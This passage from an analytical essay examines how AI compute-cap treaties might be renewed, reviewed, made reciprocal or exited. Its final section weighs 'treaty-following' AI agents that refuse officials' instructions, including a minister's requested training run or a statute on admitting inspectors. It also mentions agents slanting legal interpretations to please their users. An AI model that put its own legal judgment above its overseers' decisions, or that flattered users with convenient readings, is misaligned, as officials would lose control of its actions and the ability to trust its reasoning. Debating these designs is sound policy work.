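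Renewal can also fail for reasons unrelated to the technology. The 2010 New START treaty limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for ten years and allowed an extension of up to five. The two countries extended it in 2021, days before it would have expired. Russia's parliament voted on the extension, but the US Senate did not, because it had approved the option along with the treaty. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor. An AI agreement that needed renewal when relations were that poor might well expire too, even if both governments still thought its limits were sensible.

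Scher and colleagues chose unlimited duration instead, which avoids a renewal crisis but does not guarantee that the agreement will last. *Article XV*, an online version of their withdrawal clause, gives the example of the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which also had no end date. The United States withdrew in 2019, citing Russian violations, and Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer observe the limits.

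A review clause lets the parties change an agreement without ending it. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, all parties would meet three years after the agreement takes effect and every three years after that. Between meetings, a technical body could change definitions and other details unless the Executive Council vetoed the change. This power might matter more than the meetings, because if the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling by two-thirds a year, it will fall 27-fold between one meeting and the next.

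Frequent adjustments to an AI agreement's cap would remove one of the better excuses for overriding it, that the cap is out of date. But officials would then be changing important rules without a vote in any legislature. An American court faced this problem in a 2006 case about methyl bromide, a pesticide restricted under the Montreal Protocol because it damages the ozone layer. The treaty's members had decided how much of the pesticide countries could still use. The court held that these decisions were political commitments and not enforceable American law, partly because it doubted that Congress could hand lawmaking power to an international body.

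An American judge might treat a new compute cap set by a technical body in the same way. Congress could reduce that risk by approving a range in advance. For instance, the implementing Act might let a federal agency move the cap between 3 × 10²⁴ and 3 × 10²⁵ operations to follow the technical body's decisions. The agency would then be using a power that Congress had given it. Any change outside that range would require a new vote in Congress.

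### Statutes that depend on other countries' laws

B could also pass a statute that caps training runs only while A has a comparable law in force. If A's legislature repealed its law, B's cap would lapse without another vote. This arrangement requires no treaty, so neither country would breach one by repealing its law.

Senator Sanders's data-centre moratorium bill, S. 4214 in the U.S. Congress, contains a condition of this kind. Section 4 would require the Secretary of Commerce to ban exports of chips, computers, and networking and storage equipment to any country without "comparable" statutes or regulations in effect. The ban would cover hardware for AI data centres and for training or deploying AI at scale.

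The foreign laws would have to be comparable to laws that the United States does not yet have. Under Section 3, Congress would need to pass laws that require federal review of AI products before their release, prevent AI from displacing workers, and share the companies' wealth with the American people. The laws would also bar new data centres from raising consumers' electricity bills, harming the environment or receiving subsidies, and require them to create union jobs. Almost every country, including close allies, would fail this test on the day the bill became law, and foreign governments would struggle to match laws that Congress had not yet written.

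The condition applies only to exports. Section 3 would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres in the United States, whatever other countries did, until Congress passed the required laws and expressly ended the moratorium. Yet the bill's findings quote Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who both said they would support slowing down if others did the same.

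One feature of Section 4 could help deter overrides. If a country had earned access to American chips by regulating AI and its legislature then repealed those laws, the export ban would apply again immediately, and legislators would know this before they voted. However, the laws only have to be "in effect", so a government that never enforced them might still qualify. The bill also does not define "comparable", and the Secretary could not waive the ban for a country that was negotiating in good faith or halfway through passing its laws.

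The export ban could itself conflict with an international commitment. World Trade Organization rules generally forbid export bans, so the United States would have to rely on an exception, probably the one for national security. That exception would be easier to justify by citing dangerous AI products than by citing electricity bills or union jobs.

Congress has used a narrower condition with more success. Under the Semiconductor Chip Protection Act of 1984, foreign companies could generally protect their chip designs from copying in the United States only if their own country gave American designs similar protection. Japan passed such a law in 1985, and the European Community told its members to do so in 1986. The Act also let American officials grant temporary protection to companies from countries that were making progress toward such a law. But those countries had chip companies that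 wanted protection. A compute cap would burden AI developers, so a foreign legislature would need a stronger incentive to copy it.

Under reciprocal statutes, A and B could both lose their caps very quickly. Suppose A's legislature rewrites its law and accidentally leaves a two-week gap. If B's cap lapses automatically, B's developers can begin large runs, and A's legislators may then see no point in closing the gap. B could avoid this by waiting 60 days and requiring a named official to confirm that A had really abandoned its limit.

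If B also had a treaty with A, a statute that removed B's cap as soon as A's law changed could put B in breach, because a small lapse by A would not entitle B to suspend the treaty.

### Two proposals for leaving an agreement

If A and B make a treaty, its exit terms will affect how tempting an override is. Finke and Scher et al. both propose letting a state leave because of extraordinary events, but their other exit terms are very different.

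| | Scher and colleagues | Finke |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Unlimited | Five years, with a possible two-year extension |
| Notice period | 12 months | Four months |
| Extra duties during the notice period | Surrender or disable AI chips and chipmaking equipment | None proposed |
| Limits after leaving | Other members may act to stop the state from building superintelligence, as a last resort by force | None proposed |
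| Main danger considered | The departing state builds superintelligence | A state outside the agreement overtakes its members |

Finke derives the four-month notice period from a scenario in which a country outside the agreement, having fallen well behind, acquires enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts to build a data centre. The members need to be free of the agreement before that country can overtake them. The fastest completion of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and the fastest plan for a one-gigawatt data centre allows 12 months, so Finke chose the shorter figure. Four months is at the 28th percentile of the 86 international agreements that Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau studied, so roughly a quarter of them had shorter notice periods.

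This calculation assumes that members cannot reliably prevent or predict the outsider's progress and that construction times stay about the same. If members monitored chip sales worldwide, one could give notice when the outsider ordered its chips, and a longer notice period would be safe. If no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause. A legislature that changed its mind would then have to wait for the five-year term to end, get the other parties' consent or override the agreement.

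Scher and colleagues worry more about the state that leaves. They assume that superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone, so the departing state must not be able to build it afterwards. It would spend the 12 months moving its large clusters of AI chips abroad, under approved control, or permanently disabling them. They count a cluster as large at only 16 H100 chips, so this would probably include most commercial AI data centres. They acknowledge that these terms go further than the withdrawal clauses they found in earlier treaties.

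The terms may be too harsh to work. If B wants to leave so that it can train larger models, it has little reason to hand over its chips first. Its legislature could pass an override, keep the chips and accept the consequences, which might be no worse than those of leaving lawfully. Scher and colleagues note that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the United States or China would be even harder to coerce.

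The draft also has weaker legal support than its text suggests. Article 70 of the Vienna Convention allows a treaty to impose duties that continue after a state withdraws. But the United Nations Charter prevails over other treaties, and it prohibits force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. Scher and colleagues argue that the speed and scale of the danger could justify striking first in self-defence. Most governments do not accept that a state may use force against a threat that is not yet imminent, and it would be difficult to show that a half-built data centre poses an imminent threat.

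Suppose B gives notice, keeps its chips and starts a 90-day training run on the day its obligations end. With four months' notice, A has about seven months before B has the finished model, and with 12 months' notice it has about 15. If B's legislature overrides the cap without notice and a developer starts immediately, A has only three months. Even Finke's four-month period is valuable to A, provided that B's legislature respects it, because A can tolerate a greater risk of override if it has time to respond.

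A long withdrawal process can outlast the majority that wanted to leave. Under the Paris climate agreement, a country could not give notice of withdrawal for the first three years and then had to wait another year. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would withdraw, but the withdrawal took effect only on 4 November 2020, the day after the next presidential election. Joe Biden won that election, and the United States rejoined within months. Supporters of long notice periods can say that voters got a second chance, and critics can say that the voters of 2016 had to wait a full presidential term. The Paris Agreement required little of the United States in the meantime, so Trump had little reason to hurry, but developers under a compute cap would press the legislature to act sooner.

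A and B could use both notice periods. A state would normally give 12 months' notice, but four months would be enough if an agreed technical body found that an outsider was close to exceeding the cap. This would meet the most serious part of the security objection without letting every new majority withdraw quickly. The body's members might disagree or take too long, so the treaty should set a deadline for the finding, perhaps two weeks, and state what happens if the body misses it.

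### AI agents that follow treaties

Governments might also use software to make a treaty harder to override. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes that states design their AI agents (systems that can pursue a goal with little supervision) to follow instructions unless doing so would breach a chosen treaty. This extends an earlier proposal by Cullen O'Keefe and others for agents that refuse to break domestic law.

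Before accepting a goal or taking a step towards it, the agent would look for treaty provisions that might apply, consider how a lawyer could plausibly read them, and estimate the risk that its action would breach them. If this risk was higher than the treaty allowed, it would refuse and might suggest an alternative. For example, an agent that assigned chips to jobs in one of B's government data centres would refuse to schedule a run above the cap, even if a minister asked for it. A could then rely less on intrusive inspections.

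The agents would have to be good at legal reasoning, and the evidence that they are is mixed. In one experiment that *Treaty-Following AI* describes, AI-written arguments entered anonymously in the 2025 Jessup competition, a mock trial in international law, received average to superior scores. But the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis found that models could describe the correct method for identifying customary law without having used it to reach their answers. AI models also tend to give users the answers they want, so B's agent might choose interpretations that suited B. A would also need a way to check that B was running the same agents A had tested. *Treaty-Following AI* concludes that existing agents are probably too unreliable for the plan and proposes it for more capable systems.

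The proposal mainly concerns agents that governments use, whereas private companies do most frontier training. B could require its companies to use treaty-following agents too, but its legislature could repeal that requirement along with the cap.

*Treaty-Following AI* does not settle how such treaties should handle withdrawal. It suggests that agents could often follow the treaty's text directly, even in dualist states. An agent might then follow a rule that the state's own courts would not apply, which becomes a serious problem once the legislature has passed a contrary statute.

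If the statute only permits what the treaty forbids, the agent can comply with both. B's Act permits larger runs but does not require them, so an agent that refuses to schedule one has broken no law. Officials who want the run can still arrange it themselves. Refusing seems reasonable here, since B promised A that its agents would refuse such runs and B has not yet left the treaty.

A statute that requires a breach of the treaty is a harder case. Suppose B's legislature orders data centres to refuse foreign inspectors, and an AI agent controls the gates. If the agent admits the inspectors, it gives the treaty a higher rank than B's constitution may allow, and it defies a law that B's judges would enforce against a human guard. If it turns them away, the software has failed in the situation A was worried about.

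The agent could instead take no action and tell a responsible official why. B could still refuse the inspectors, but a named person would have to do it. This fits a country like the United States or Germany, where a clear later statute prevails over a treaty in court. In the Netherlands, where a sufficiently precise treaty rule would prevail over the statute, the agent could follow the treaty. But taking no action is not always neutral, because a gate that stays shut keeps the inspectors out. A and B would need to agree in advance what each agent does while it waits for an answer.

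The agent also has to recognise when a statute really conflicts with a treaty. American judges read similar "notwithstanding" clauses differently in the Rhodesian chrome and PLO cases, and an AI agent should not settle such a question for a whole government. Where it is plausible either that the statute overrides the treaty or that it does not, the agent should look for an action that complies with both. If it finds none, it should refer the matter to officials who can ask a court.

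B's legislature could always order officials to replace the agents or remove the treaty from their instructions. Treaty-following agents would therefore slow an override but could not prevent it. They would be more useful to A if the treaty required B to register them and if A received an automatic alert whenever anyone changed their instructions. B's officials could disable the alert too, but A would notice if the regular signals from B's data centres stopped.
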